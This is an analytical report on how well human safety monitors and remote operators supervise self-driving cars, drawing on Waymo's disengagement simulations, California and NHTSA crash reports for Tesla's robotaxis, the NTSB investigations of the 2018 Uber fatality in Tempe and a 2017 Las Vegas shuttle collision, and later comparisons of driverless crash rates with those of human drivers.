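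Neither percentage measures the miss probability, p, because p covers only errors by the system. Schwall and colleagues found that nearly all 47 events involved a traffic violation or other mistake by someone outside the Waymo car. Six simulated contacts come closest to autonomy failures. In four, the Waymo car turned right across a vehicle that was trying to pass on the right. In the other two, it moved sideways in front of a vehicle in the next lane, although one of those vehicles was traveling more than 30 miles an hour over the limit. Monitors took over in all six and avoided the contact or made it less severe. Six successes out of six are compatible with a p as high as 39%.

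Having the right of way doesn't prove that a car drove well. Four drivers ran into the back of Waymo cars that had stopped or nearly stopped at right turns. In three other events, a pedestrian or cyclist touched a car that had just stopped, and the researchers acknowledge that the person may not have expected it to stop as it did. A human driver might have moved more predictably.

### Severity and the value of the monitors

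In simulation, the contacts that monitors prevented were generally worse than the ones that happened. Schwall and colleagues graded each event from S0, with no injury expected, to S3, with possible critical injuries. They expected at least a minor injury in 10% or more of S1 events. Thirteen of the 29 simulated contacts were graded S1, compared with four of the 18 actual ones, and no event was graded higher. Seven events with a monitor on board, five of them simulated, were severe enough to set off an airbag in at least one vehicle.

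In one of the five, a car was coming toward the Waymo vehicle at night in the wrong lane. The software would have braked to a stop, and the other car would have hit it at 29 miles an hour. The monitor avoided the crash. Nobody would have blamed the software for it, but an operator deciding whether to keep monitors should still count such cases, because passengers lose that protection when the monitor leaves.

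In the cost model, a monitor at $2 a mile would have cost about $450,000 for each contact prevented, far more than a typical contact in this record would have cost, since most involved no expected injury. Even if each contact had cost $78,000, the national average for a two-car collision, the monitors would have prevented only 35 cents of damage per mile. Preventing minor crashes alone therefore gave Waymo little financial reason to keep the monitors.

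The case for keeping monitors rested on severe crashes, but 6.1 million miles is too little driving to establish much about them. No S2 or S3 event occurred, actual or simulated, which rules out only rates above one per 2 million miles, with 95% confidence. If severe crashes were that frequent without monitors and cost more than $4 million each on average, preventing them would by itself have justified the $2 per mile. Schwall and colleagues also considered the mileage too small for conclusions about severe events, and Waymo relied on simulation and closed-course tests for those.

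### Waymo's control of the simulation

Waymo employed the monitors, wrote the software, built the proprietary models of human behavior and decided what counted as a contact. It also had an interest in the result, because fewer simulated contacts make the software look safer. The paper includes diagrams of the worst simulated crashes, one of them close to the S2 boundary, and a company trying to hide bad results would be unlikely to publish those. But outsiders can't repeat the calculation without the recordings and models.

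The most important assumption is probably that each modeled person responds in one fixed way. If a typical driver behind the vehicle would have braked in time, but one in five would have been looking at a phone, the simulation shows no collision, although 100 such takeovers would have prevented about 20 collisions. Schwall and colleagues suggest assigning probabilities to different responses, which would solve this problem but make the model more complicated.

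Small errors of this kind matter because disengagements were so common. Fewer than 0.1% of them led to contact in the simulation, so 29 simulated contacts imply more than 29,000 disengagements, or at least one every 210 miles. If one in 1,000 of the disengagements with no simulated contact would really have ended in contact without a monitor, the monitors prevented about 56 contacts instead of 27, and the share they prevented rises from 59% to 75%. The simulation could also have overcounted contacts. If a third of the 27 would not have happened because the other driver would have reacted better than the simulated one, the share falls to 49%.

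The monitors may not be typical either. Waymo chose people with good driving records, trained them in defensive driving and checked them continually for drowsiness. Another company can't assume its own monitors would prevent the same share of crashes.

### California's disengagement reports

California's disengagement reports cover more companies than any other public record. *Disengagement Cause-and-Effect Relationships Extraction Using an NLP Pipeline* (2021) explains that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles has let companies test autonomous cars on public roads since September 2014, with an operator in the driving seat. In return, companies must report every collision and submit a yearly report that gives the miles driven and the date, location and cause of each disengagement.

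Researchers like these reports because disengagements are much more common than crashes. *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data* (2021) uses the reports of 34 manufacturers from December 2017 to November 2019. It gives another reason for using them, which is that responsibility for a collision can be hard to determine. But responsibility for a disengagement is no clearer, since people initiate most disengagements, often as a precaution. *Areas of Improvement for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) notes that disengagements initiated by the software became less frequent over time, while those initiated by people did not.

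These reports are an unreliable basis for ranking companies, because disengagement rates depend partly on the drivers. Some drivers intervene more readily than others, and the rate can fall as they come to trust the system, even if the system hasn't improved. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) gives the lowest rate for 2019 as 76 disengagements per million miles and considers whether a regulator could set a maximum. But a company could lower its rate by telling monitors to wait longer before intervening, which would make its testing more dangerous.

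The definition of a disengagement matters at least as much. In 2019, Waymo's Phoenix cars had more than 4,700 disengagements per million miles, over 60 times California's lowest rate. Schwall and colleagues counted every switch out of automated mode, while California's rules cover a narrower set related to safety. Fleets also test on different roads. Cruise and Zoox tested in San Francisco, where a car has many more chances to go wrong per mile than on an empty highway.

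The reports don't contain enough information to calculate p either, because their disengagement totals include precautions as well as interventions that prevented a crash. A study cited in *Areas of Improvement for Autonomous Vehicles* found one accident per 178 disengagements, or about 0.6%, but p could be much higher. Suppose a fleet has 1,780 disengagements and ten crashes that its monitors failed to prevent. If only 20 of the disengagements prevented a crash and the rest were precautions, the monitors faced 30 dangerous failures and missed ten, so p is 33%. These numbers are invented, but Waymo found that fewer than one disengagement in 1,000 would have led to contact, which suggests that precautions can make up nearly all of the total.

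*Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* (2021) matched crash reports to disengagement reports for 2015 to 2019 and found that some disengagements mentioned in the crash reports were missing from the disengagement reports. California does not require standard terms for the causes of disengagements, so the researchers devised their own categories. They found 41 disengagements linked to crashes and attributed none of them to a fault in perception, hardware or software.

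Software and hardware problems cause many disengagements overall, so the absence of such faults could mean that monitors usually caught them in time, as Waymo's monitors did in the six cases closest to autonomy failures. It could also mean that companies preferred to describe the other driver's behavior. A crash in which the monitor never took over wouldn't be among the 41.

The reports would be much more useful if companies had to simulate what would have happened without each takeover and include the result, and if someone outside the company checked a sample. Engineers can already use the reports to identify common causes of takeovers, and the reports can show a trend within one company if its roads, instructions and monitors stay the same.

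### Tesla's Robotaxi crashes in Austin

Tesla began offering robotaxi rides in Austin, Texas, in June 2025, with an employee on board as a safety monitor. Within weeks, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the U.S. road safety regulator, contacted the company about videos of its cars driving on the wrong side of the road and braking erratically (CBS News, *Tesla robotaxis involved in 14 crashes since launching in Austin, Texas*). In July, Fortune (2025) cited a near-accident with an oncoming train as evidence that the cars still needed monitors. These incidents show that the cars made dangerous errors, but nobody outside Tesla knows how many crashes the monitors prevented.

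Companies must report crashes of automated vehicles to NHTSA. Until May 2026, Tesla withheld the written descriptions of all its crashes as confidential, while Waymo, Zoox, Avride and May Mobility published theirs. *Tesla's Robotaxi crashes in Austin from July 2025 to March 2026* (Alvarez, 2026) lists the 17 descriptions that Tesla then released, all of crashes that happened with a monitor on board.

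| What happened | Crashes | Speed of the Tesla |
|---|---|---|
| Another road user ran into it | 8 | Stationary in six; 2 and 6 mph in the others |
| It made contact while driving itself | 7 | 1 to 27 mph |
| A remote operator drove it into something | 2 | 8 and 9 mph |

Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026) concludes that inattentive human drivers caused most of the crashes, but by Alvarez's labels, other road users caused eight of the 17, slightly less than half. In one, a pedicab brushed a mirror. In another, an SUV rear-ended a Tesla that was waiting to turn right, and the monitor reported minor pain. As in Phoenix, a monitor could have done little to prevent most of these eight crashes.

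The seven contacts in which the car was driving itself are more useful for judging supervision. One was with a dog that ran into an intersection, and the other six were with stationary objects. The car reversed into a wooden pole at 1 mile an hour and into a curb at 2, scraped a parked tow truck at 4, drove into a metal chain at 6, and caught its mirror on a trailer hitch at 18. It also hit a curb at 17 after uneven pavement had punctured a tire. Waymo, by contrast, recorded no contact with a fixed object, actual or simulated, in 6.1 million miles.

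Reaction time can't explain most of these misses. At 4 miles an hour a car covers about six feet a second, so a monitor who had seen that the gap was too narrow could have stopped it. But it's difficult to judge from inside a car whether a mirror will clear a truck, especially when somebody else is steering, and a monitor in the front seat can't easily see a pole behind the rear bumper. A monitor who stopped the car at every tight gap would also make the service unusable. The likely consequence is some scraped paint, so Tesla may reasonably have accepted a high p for these errors. That p can't be used to estimate the p for misreading a pedestrian at 30 miles an hour.

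### Crashes under remote driving

In July 2025, a Tesla stopped at the side of a street and wouldn't proceed, so the monitor asked for help. A remote operator took control, accelerated, turned left, drove up a curb and hit a metal fence at 8 miles an hour. In January 2026, another monitor asked for help with navigation, and the remote operator drove into a construction barricade at 9 miles an hour. Neither car had a passenger.

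Two people were supervising each of these cars, and neither prevented the crash. The remote operator had the controls but saw the street only through cameras and after a delay, while the monitor could see the fence directly but may not have had a brake. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* places the monitor behind the wheel in both crashes, but Tesla's filings mention only that one was present. Electrek had earlier described Tesla's monitors as keeping a finger on a kill switch. Even a monitor with full controls might have hesitated. At Volvo's test track, drivers saw an obstacle and waited for the car to avoid it. A monitor who has just asked an expert for help has at least as much reason to wait.

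A company that uses both on-board monitors and remote operators should therefore decide in advance which of them is responsible for stopping the car. The simplest rule would be that the on-board monitor can always override the remote operator and regularly practices doing so.

Remote operators have since crashed three more Teslas, in Houston, Dallas and Austin, all at 2 miles an hour or less. Electrek observes that every remote intervention in a crash report ended in a collision, but crash reports include only the interventions that did. Tesla doesn't publish how often remote operators take control, so the five crashes could come from 50 interventions or 50,000.

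Waymo told a U.S. senator in February 2026 that its remote staff advise the car and don't drive it. It has a tool for moving a stuck car at 2 miles an hour with the steering fixed, but had used it only in training. None of the more than 2,700 crash reports that Waymo and Zoox have filed since 2021 describes a remote operator driving, according to *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026). Waymo's approach avoids crashes in which a remote operator is driving, but a car that can't be driven remotely may block a street for longer.

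### Miles per crash

Tesla has given a clear mileage for its supervised service only once, on an earnings call in autumn 2025, when it said the Austin fleet had driven 250,000 miles since launch. Electrek divided this by the four crashes it attributed to the service to get one crash per 62,500 miles. The filings now list seven crashes by the end of September, which gives one per 36,000 miles, or one per 31,000 if the crash in October came before the call. With only seven crashes, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from one per 17,000 miles to one per 89,000.

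The most favorable end of that range is still much worse than Waymo's one contact per 321,000 supervised miles in Phoenix, even though Waymo counted every touch. The comparison is fairer than most because both fleets had monitors, but it can't isolate the effect of the software. Waymo's monitors had a steering wheel and pedals, its cars drove in the suburbs of Phoenix, and the company had been testing on public roads for ten years.

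Later mileages for Tesla are estimates. *Tesla's own Robotaxi data confirms crash rate 3x worse than humans* gives about 500,000 miles, based on a chart in the company's report for the last quarter of 2025, while Fortune (2026) gives 700,000 paid miles through November and an estimated 800,000 by mid-January. Fortune divided the 800,000 miles by 14 crashes to get one crash per 57,000 miles. Tesla's figure for the average driver is one minor collision per 229,000 miles, so Fortune concluded that average drivers would have had about four crashes over the same distance.

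The comparison is partly unfair to Tesla because the 14 crashes include a pedicab touching a mirror and a tire touching a curb, which human drivers rarely report. Schwall and colleagues warn against comparing such counts with police records, citing an NHTSA estimate that 60% of crashes with only property damage are never reported to the police. If people have one police-reported crash per 500,000 miles and all of them caused only property damage, the real rate would be one per 200,000 miles, still excluding contacts that cause no damage. National averages also include highway miles, where crashes are less frequent than on city streets.

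In another respect the comparison favors Tesla, because human drivers have no monitor beside them. If Tesla's monitors prevented half of all contacts, the cars would have had about 14 in their first 250,000 miles without them, or one every 18,000 miles. If the monitors prevented nine in ten, there would have been 70, or one every 3,600 miles. The crash reports don't show which estimate is closer. Deciding whether the cars were ready to drive without monitors would also require Tesla's takeover records and a simulation like Waymo's.

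### Crashes since Tesla began removing monitors

Tesla began withdrawing monitors from some cars in January 2026, and crashes with a monitor on board have since become a small part of its filings. Motorhead counts 19 such crashes through September 2026, two of them with injuries. The two after Alvarez's 17 appear to be one in April, when a pickup truck hit a stopped Tesla, and one in August, when a Cybercab, Tesla's two-seat robotaxi, drove into a water-filled pothole. Asianet Newsable's *Tesla Robotaxi Rear-Ended While Stopped at Stop Sign, NHTSA Filing Shows* describes the April crash.

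Tesla also tests Cybercabs with steering wheels in several states, with a driver at the controls. It reports their crashes separately, under driver-assistance systems. AutoGuide's *NHTSA Reports 8 Tesla Cybercab Crashes, Including One At High Speed* lists four in September 2026. One Cybercab collided with another car at 53 miles an hour on a highway in Philadelphia. Two other crashes, in Texas and Utah, caused minor injuries, and one of them sent someone to the hospital. In the fourth, in Florida, the Cybercab was stationary. Tesla again withheld the descriptions, so outsiders can't tell whether the software made a mistake, the driver tried to correct it or another vehicle was to blame.

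These test cars have no published mileage. Tesla's safety report for its robotaxis covers only miles without an employee on board, as Tesla Mag explains in *3,1 millions de miles sans conducteur et zéro blessé*. In December 2026 the company announced a total of 10 million autonomous miles, but Kothari notes in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that it was unclear whether this included supervised driving.

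All four Cybercab crashes in driverless service or with a passive monitor happened at 5 miles an hour or less, and none caused an injury. But Tesla keeps its robotaxi service on slow streets and in parking lots and sends test drivers onto highways, where any crash is likely to be worse, so these records don't show that supervision makes crashes more serious. Most operators will probably also keep monitors where they trust the system least. A fair comparison of supervised and unsupervised cars therefore has to match the roads, the speeds and the software version.

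## Crash investigations in which the monitor did not prevent the harm

Crash records show how often supervised vehicles hit something, but they seldom show why the monitor didn't intervene. In a few cases, investigators have reconstructed the last seconds from cabin video and software logs. The most detailed reconstruction is of a crash in Tempe, Arizona, on the night of March 18, 2018, when an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg. She was the first pedestrian recorded as killed in a collision with a self-driving car.

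*Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) is the final report of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a U.S. agency that investigates accidents but does not assign blame or legal liability. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had installed its own driving system in a Volvo XC90. The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, was alone in the car on her second lap of an 11.2-mile test loop. The software had been driving for 19 minutes when the car hit Herzberg, a 49-year-old pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle across a dry, lit road at a place with no crosswalk.

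### The last six seconds in Tempe

| Seconds before impact | Software | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | Drives at 44 mph | Looks down toward the center console, where she had put her phone |
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg; the software classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 | Reclassifies her as an unknown object and predicts that it will stay still | Still looking down |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Alternates between "vehicle" and "unknown object" | Still looking down |
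| 2.6 | Reclassifies her as a bicycle, soon predicted to travel along the next lane | Still looking down |
| 1.5 | Reclassifies her as an unknown object partly in the car's lane; plans to steer around it | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Reclassifies her as a bicycle directly ahead; withholds braking for one second | Looks up about one second before impact |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
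| 0.02 | Switches off when the operator takes over | Starts to steer, at 39 mph |

The operator braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

The software detected Herzberg early but failed to predict her path. Each time it changed her classification, it discarded her previous positions and treated her as a new object, even though she was walking steadily across the road. It also was not programmed to account by default for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. It could predict such a crossing from a person's movement only after consistently classifying them as a pedestrian, which it never did with Herzberg.

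Uber had restricted the car's response to emergencies. If avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 meters per second squared (0.71 g), the software waited one second before acting. Engineers added this delay because they feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. The delay gave the operator time to take over, but the car did not alert her when it began. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision entirely, not if it could only make the collision less severe.

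Another limit kept braking from building up faster than 5 meters per second cubed. At that rate the car would have needed 1.4 seconds to reach its maximum permitted braking, and it had only 1.2. Uber later raised the limit to 20. With that limit and no delay, the car would have reached Herzberg's position at roughly 23 miles an hour, a speed at which most pedestrians survive, instead of 39.

### Whether an attentive operator could have stopped in time

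The operator began to steer about a second after looking up, close to the 0.83-second average reaction time of the test drivers in California. Earlier in the trip, she had taken control three seconds after the system warned her that it was disengaging. She could evidently respond to an alert, but because the system misclassified Herzberg, it did not alert her until a fifth of a second before impact.

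The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start responding. The car came out of a curve 3.9 seconds before impact, 243 feet away from her. The agency estimated that full braking within 1.9 seconds of that point would have stopped the car in time. That limit seems too strict, because the agency apparently subtracted the 2.1 seconds the car needed to stop from the time it would have taken to reach her at full speed. The car needed about 70 feet to stop, so an operator who braked hard 2.6 seconds after leaving the curve could still have stopped short of her.

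That is almost exactly the average response time of participants in the virtual-reality experiment who expected to take over. An average response might barely have avoided the collision, and a slower one would have made it less severe. Some attentive monitors would probably have hesitated, as drivers did on Volvo's test track. The agency reasonably concluded that an attentive operator would "likely" have avoided or mitigated the crash, but attention alone would not have guaranteed that.

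The first public account was more favorable to Uber. Tempe's police chief suggested that the collision would have been difficult to avoid whether a person or the software was driving, because Herzberg had emerged from the shadows. In the dashboard video, Herzberg becomes visible only about two seconds before impact. But investigators who visited the site found it considerably brighter than it looked in the video. In a test there four nights after the crash, an officer in the same car saw a stand-in for Herzberg from 637 feet away.

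### How the operator became the only safeguard

The Volvo's own emergency braking could detect pedestrians, but it switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Both companies considered the two systems incompatible, because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations of Herzberg's movement. The braking system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to below 10 miles an hour in the other three.

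Volvo had an interest in the result, and its simulation assumed ideal sensors. However, Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organization, recreated the crash on a closed course with a dummy pushing a bicycle, and the standard Volvo either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it. The factory system would therefore probably have prevented the collision or made it less severe. When Uber resumed road tests nine months after the crash, it had changed its radar frequencies and worked with Volvo to resolve the conflict between braking commands. Uber could have made these changes before testing on public roads.

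Uber had also removed the second operator, who until the autumn of 2017 sat in the passenger seat and recorded unusual events on a laptop. Uber installed a tablet to make the recording simpler and had the driver do it, which allowed the company to put more cars on the road. Fortune (2019) reports that other companies, such as General Motors' Cruise, used two operators. Uber maintained that the second person had been there to collect data, not for safety. According to a 2018 New York Times report, some employees had warned managers that people working alone would struggle to stay alert.

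The NTSB concluded that the second operator had been a safeguard, regardless of the job description, because this person could notice hazards and remind the driver of their duties. A driver also seems unlikely to stream a television show for a whole trip beside a colleague whose job is to observe the drive. Uber's fleet had driven the loop about 50,000 times, or roughly 560,000 miles. At $2 a mile, a second operator on every trip would have cost about $1.1 million.

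The remaining safeguard was supervision of the operators. Each car had a camera facing the driver, but managers rarely reviewed the video, usually only after someone reported a possible violation. Even so, between April 2017 and February 2018 they found 18 operators breaking the rule against using phones. Uber dismissed nine and retrained nine. Because managers seldom checked without a report, they probably missed other violations.

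Nothing in Vasquez's employment record would have alerted her supervisors. She had completed three weeks of training and driven the loop in automated mode 73 times, and Uber had given her a performance award for the last quarter of 2017. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed her video. The fleet's crash record also looked reassuring. Another vehicle had hit the test car in 33 of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents in automated mode since September 2016. The software had driven the car into an object only once, when it hit a bent post in a bicycle lane.

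No government agency had reviewed Uber's arrangements either. Arizona had no approval process for road tests. An order signed 17 days before the crash required companies testing empty cars to submit a written statement about safety and legal compliance. Companies with an operator on board did not have to submit one, so the state in effect treated the operator's presence as sufficient protection.

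### Findings and changes after the crash

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. It found that Uber contributed through inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and a lack of measures against complacency, and it attributed all three to a poor safety culture. It found that insufficient state oversight and Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs also contributed.

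The agency issued six recommendations. It asked NHTSA to require safety self-assessments from companies testing on public roads and to evaluate them. At the time, 16 companies had submitted voluntary assessments, while 62 held testing permits in California alone. The agency asked Arizona to make companies apply for permission to test, with a plan for managing inattentive operators included in the application, and to have experts review the applications. It asked an association of state motor vehicle administrators to encourage other states to do the same, and it asked Uber to finish building a system for identifying and managing safety risks.

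Uber stopped all road tests after the crash and resumed them in Pittsburgh in December 2018, on a one-mile loop at no more than 25 miles an hour. It made changes to each of the safeguards that had been missing or weak:

| Safeguard | Before the crash | After testing resumed |
|---|---|---|
| Operators in the car | One | Two |
| Attention checks | Occasional review of recordings | A chime if the driver looks away for several seconds, and a report to a supervisor |
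| Volvo's emergency braking | Off during automated driving | On |
| Uber's emergency braking | One-second delay; no hard braking merely to reduce severity | No delay; hard braking even if a collision is unavoidable |
| Pedestrians away from crosswalks | Not assumed to be crossing | May be crossing; the software keeps their past positions |
| Driving time | Up to 10 hours a day | Up to 4 hours a shift, with a break after 2 |

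Uber simulated the crash with software from September 2018, which identified Herzberg 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time to avoid her. Engineers wrote that software knowing how the earlier version had failed, so the simulation shows that they fixed this failure but doesn't show whether they would have anticipated the next one. The second operator and attention checks protect more generally because they can help with errors that engineers have not yet found.

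### The prosecution and the sale of Uber's unit

Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks of her death, for an undisclosed sum. The local prosecutor withdrew from the criminal case because of an earlier partnership with Uber, so another county's attorney reviewed it. *Liability Design for Autonomous Vehicles and Human-Driven Vehicles* (Di, Chen and Talley, 2020) quotes that attorney's conclusion that there was "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation."

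In 2020, a grand jury charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment in July 2023, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. No court decided at trial how much of the responsibility was hers.

In December 2020, Uber agreed to transfer its self-driving unit to Aurora, a competing developer. It also invested $400 million in Aurora and received a stake of about 26%. Uber had lost nine months of road testing and its Arizona program because of the crash, but the crash didn't lead directly to the sale. Investors had valued the unit at $7.25 billion in 2019, a year after Herzberg's death. By late 2020, the pandemic had reduced demand for rides, and Uber was trying to become profitable by giving up expensive projects.

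### Negligence, or a task that people predictably fail

The case that Vasquez was negligent is strong. She knew that Uber prohibited phone use and could dismiss her for it. She had been driving for only about 45 minutes, and investigators found no sign of fatigue. Her account began streaming a television show at 9:16 p.m., about three minutes before the car entered a public road, and the stream continued until after the crash. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down toward the console, once for 26.5 seconds. She told investigators that her personal phone had been in her purse and that she had been using the tablet, but this was inconsistent with the tablet's log.

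The operator's distraction began before her watch did, so the vigilance decrement cannot explain it. Another explanation is complacency built up over earlier trips. The NTSB described her long distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, citing research on how poorly people monitor machines. Its vice chairman, Bruce Landsberg, attributed her behavior to 73 successful trips around the same loop. According to Streetsblog USA, Uber acknowledged that it had underestimated how difficult the operators' job would be.

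These explanations are compatible, because an operator can be responsible for a lapse that the employer should have expected from someone. Most operators might have watched the road that night, and Vasquez could have chosen to do so. But a company with hundreds of operators can't rely on every one of them making that choice on every trip. If operators are dangerously distracted only 1% of the time, and the fleet has 100 failures that leave a few seconds to react, the chance that at least one failure coincides with a distracted operator is 63%.

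The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for situations in which the person closest to an automated system takes the blame for its failure. A car's crumple zone collapses in a collision to protect the people inside. Elish argues that blaming the operator can likewise protect the technology and the company behind it, even when the operator had little control over what happened.

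The criminal case fits this description well. Prosecutors charged only Vasquez, the operator, although Uber's managers and engineers had removed her colleague from the car, disabled the factory-installed automatic braking and delayed braking by Uber's own system. The description fits the crash itself less well. Vasquez had a steering wheel, a brake pedal and probably enough time to use them, so she had much more control than the people Elish is most concerned about. The federal investigators also considered Uber's decisions, not just hers.

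How blame is divided also affects the incentives for future tests. If a company expects its operators to bear the criminal liability, it has less reason to pay for cameras, second operators and backup brakes. But if operators never face consequences, they have less reason to obey the rule against phones. Even severe penalties don't deter much when violations are unlikely to be discovered. Vasquez already risked dismissal for breaking the phone rule, but nobody was checking. Regular review of the video would probably have influenced operators more than the remote chance of prosecution, and it could have caught violations before anyone died.

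### A shuttle attendant without the controls

In Las Vegas, an attentive monitor could not prevent a collision because the controls were out of reach. NTSB's *Low-Speed Collision Between Truck-Tractor and Autonomous Shuttle* describes a minor crash on November 8, 2017, the first day a small driverless shuttle carried passengers. The shuttle had no steering wheel or pedals. It was carrying seven passengers and an attendant, who could drive it with a hand-held controller, but the controller was in a storage compartment at one end of the cabin.

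A delivery truck was backing into an alley when the shuttle approached. The shuttle detected it from 148 feet away, slowed and stopped about 10 feet short of it, as its programming required. The attendant pressed an emergency stop button just before the shuttle came to rest. The truck kept moving. The attendant waved and struck the window with his palm to get the driver's attention, and 11 seconds after the shuttle stopped, the truck's front tire hit it. Nobody was hurt.

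The emergency button turned off the motor and applied the brakes, but the shuttle needed to move. With the controller, the attendant could have driven it out of the way or sounded its horn. Eleven seconds should have been enough for an attendant already holding the controller, but possibly not for one who had to get it first. Navya, the manufacturer, could watch the shuttle from a control center in France, but it did not drive its vehicles remotely because the transmission delay made this unsafe.

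The shuttle followed its programming, and the city first said that it "did what it was supposed to do" (Fortune, 2017), but a human driver could have honked or backed away. The truck driver told investigators that he knew the shuttle was automated and had assumed it would stop a reasonable distance away. The official probable cause, quoted in Heavy Duty Trucking, was the truck driver's backing maneuver and this expectation. The finding also lists as a contributing factor that the attendant was not in a position to take manual control. Keolis, which operated the shuttle, afterwards told attendants to take the controller out at the start of each trip and keep it available.

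The attendant had more time than an operator in Tempe would have had and was paying attention, so better vigilance training would have made no difference. Without usable controls, p can be close to 1 however alert the monitor is.

### Why these cases cannot give a miss rate

The Las Vegas collision was so minor that the NTSB would not normally have investigated it. The agency did so because the vehicle was automated, an official explained in Occupational Health & Safety's *NTSB Releases Results of Investigation Into Collision Between Self-Driving Shuttle and Commercial* (2019). Mass Transit's *NTSB Launches Investigators to Self-Driving Vehicle Crash* (2017) quotes the agency's policy of choosing highway crashes that can advance its knowledge of safety issues. Cases chosen this way are informative about how supervision fails, but they are not a representative sample of crashes, let alone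 of autonomy failures.

A death rate calculated only from the Tempe test loop is biased upward, since the loop is of interest only because someone died there. One death in 560,000 miles on the loop would be about 160 times the U.S. rate, but Uber's cars had driven many other miles without a death. Including those miles would lower the rate, though with a single death it would still be very uncertain. Nor could it be used to estimate p, because investigators do not know how many similar failures operators had caught.

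Uber could have estimated operators' inattention much better from the video it already had. If reviewers had watched 1,000 randomly chosen ten-second clips, less than three hours of video in total, they could have estimated the share in which operators were looking away to within about three percentage points.

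## What happened after monitors were withdrawn

Waymo, Cruise, Aurora and Tesla have all put vehicles on public roads with nobody in the driving seat, but Uber never ran a service without operators. Waymo withdrew its monitors over several years and has by far the longest driverless record. Tesla began running driverless vehicles in January 2026 and expanded within months. Cruise stopped after a single crash in 2023, and Aurora put a person back in the driving seat within three weeks.

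### How Waymo withdrew its monitors

Waymo first ran cars on public roads with no one in the driver's seat in autumn 2017, in a suburb of Phoenix, with an employee in the back. Most of the fleet kept its monitors, including the cars in the paid taxi service that opened there in December 2018. Waymo later let only a small group of invited riders travel without a monitor, until it opened driverless rides to the general public in October 2020.

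The company then repeated the sequence elsewhere. In San Francisco it began with monitors on board, then let employees ride in driverless cars, then invited riders, then the public. It opened freeways last, again to employees first. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, a preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), give Waymo's driverless mileage by city:

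| City | Service began | Driverless miles that year | Driverless miles in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 2020 | 74,000 | 20.9 million |
| San Francisco | 2022 | 70,000 | 13.5 million |
| Los Angeles | 2023 | 140,000 | 5.03 million |

Waymo started small in each city but expanded faster in the later ones. In Los Angeles, it went from 140,000 miles to 36 times as many within a year. By Bishop and colleagues' bootstrapping formula, 140,000 clean miles justify an expansion of that size at 95% confidence only if the operator is already about 94% sure that the system has no dangerous faults. The early miles in Los Angeles therefore added almost nothing to the case for expansion. Waymo's confidence must have come mainly from simulation, supervised driving and the other two cities, and it depended on Los Angeles having no problems that hadn't shown up there.

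Waymo reported 170.7 million driverless miles through December 2025, and a September 2026 report put the total at 271 million through the end of June. The fleet therefore drove about 100 million miles in six months, roughly 1,500 times the driverless mileage in Waymo's first Phoenix safety paper.

### Waymo's driverless crash record

Trent Victor, who had led the Volvo test-track experiments, later moved to Waymo and led its 2023 paper on the first million driverless miles. The cars had 20 contacts over that distance, and nobody reported an injury. Two were serious enough to qualify for a federal crash database. In more than half of the 20, a human driver ran into a stationary Waymo car. A million miles was too few to draw conclusions about serious injuries, so the later papers compare Waymo's crash record over larger mileages with that of human drivers.

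Two peer-reviewed comparisons came from teams that included Waymo employees. Di Lillo and colleagues used liability claims from the insurer Swiss Re, which avoids relying on police reports that miss many minor crashes. Kusano and colleagues used police-reported crashes and later extended their work to 56.7 million miles. Teoh and colleagues, who work for an institute funded by insurers, are the most independent of the three groups.

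| Comparison | Driverless miles | What it counts | Difference from human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Di Lillo and colleagues | 3.8 million | Property damage claims | 76% lower |
| Kusano and colleagues, 2024 | 7.1 million | Police-reported crashes | 55% lower |
| Kusano and colleagues, 2025 | 56.7 million | Crashes with serious injuries | 85% lower |
| Teoh and colleagues | 50 million | Crashes worth reporting to the police | 68% lower |
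| Waymo, September 2026 | 271 million | Crashes with any injury | 82% lower |

The rows overlap, because each new total includes most of the earlier miles.

Teoh and colleagues read the companies' descriptions of 977 crashes and near-crashes from July 2021 to December 2024. For each, they asked whether a reasonable person would have called the police if the car had carried no expensive sensors and no company name. Two of the three researchers had to agree, and they counted a "maybe" as a yes. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 crashes that met this test, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same cities on the same classes of road. Accounting only for sampling error, the reduction could be anywhere from 60% to 75%.

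The advantage varied by city. Waymo's rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3% higher, but that is based on only two crashes. Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often than human drivers did. Other drivers also ran into Waymo's cars about 40% less often, though that difference could be due to chance.

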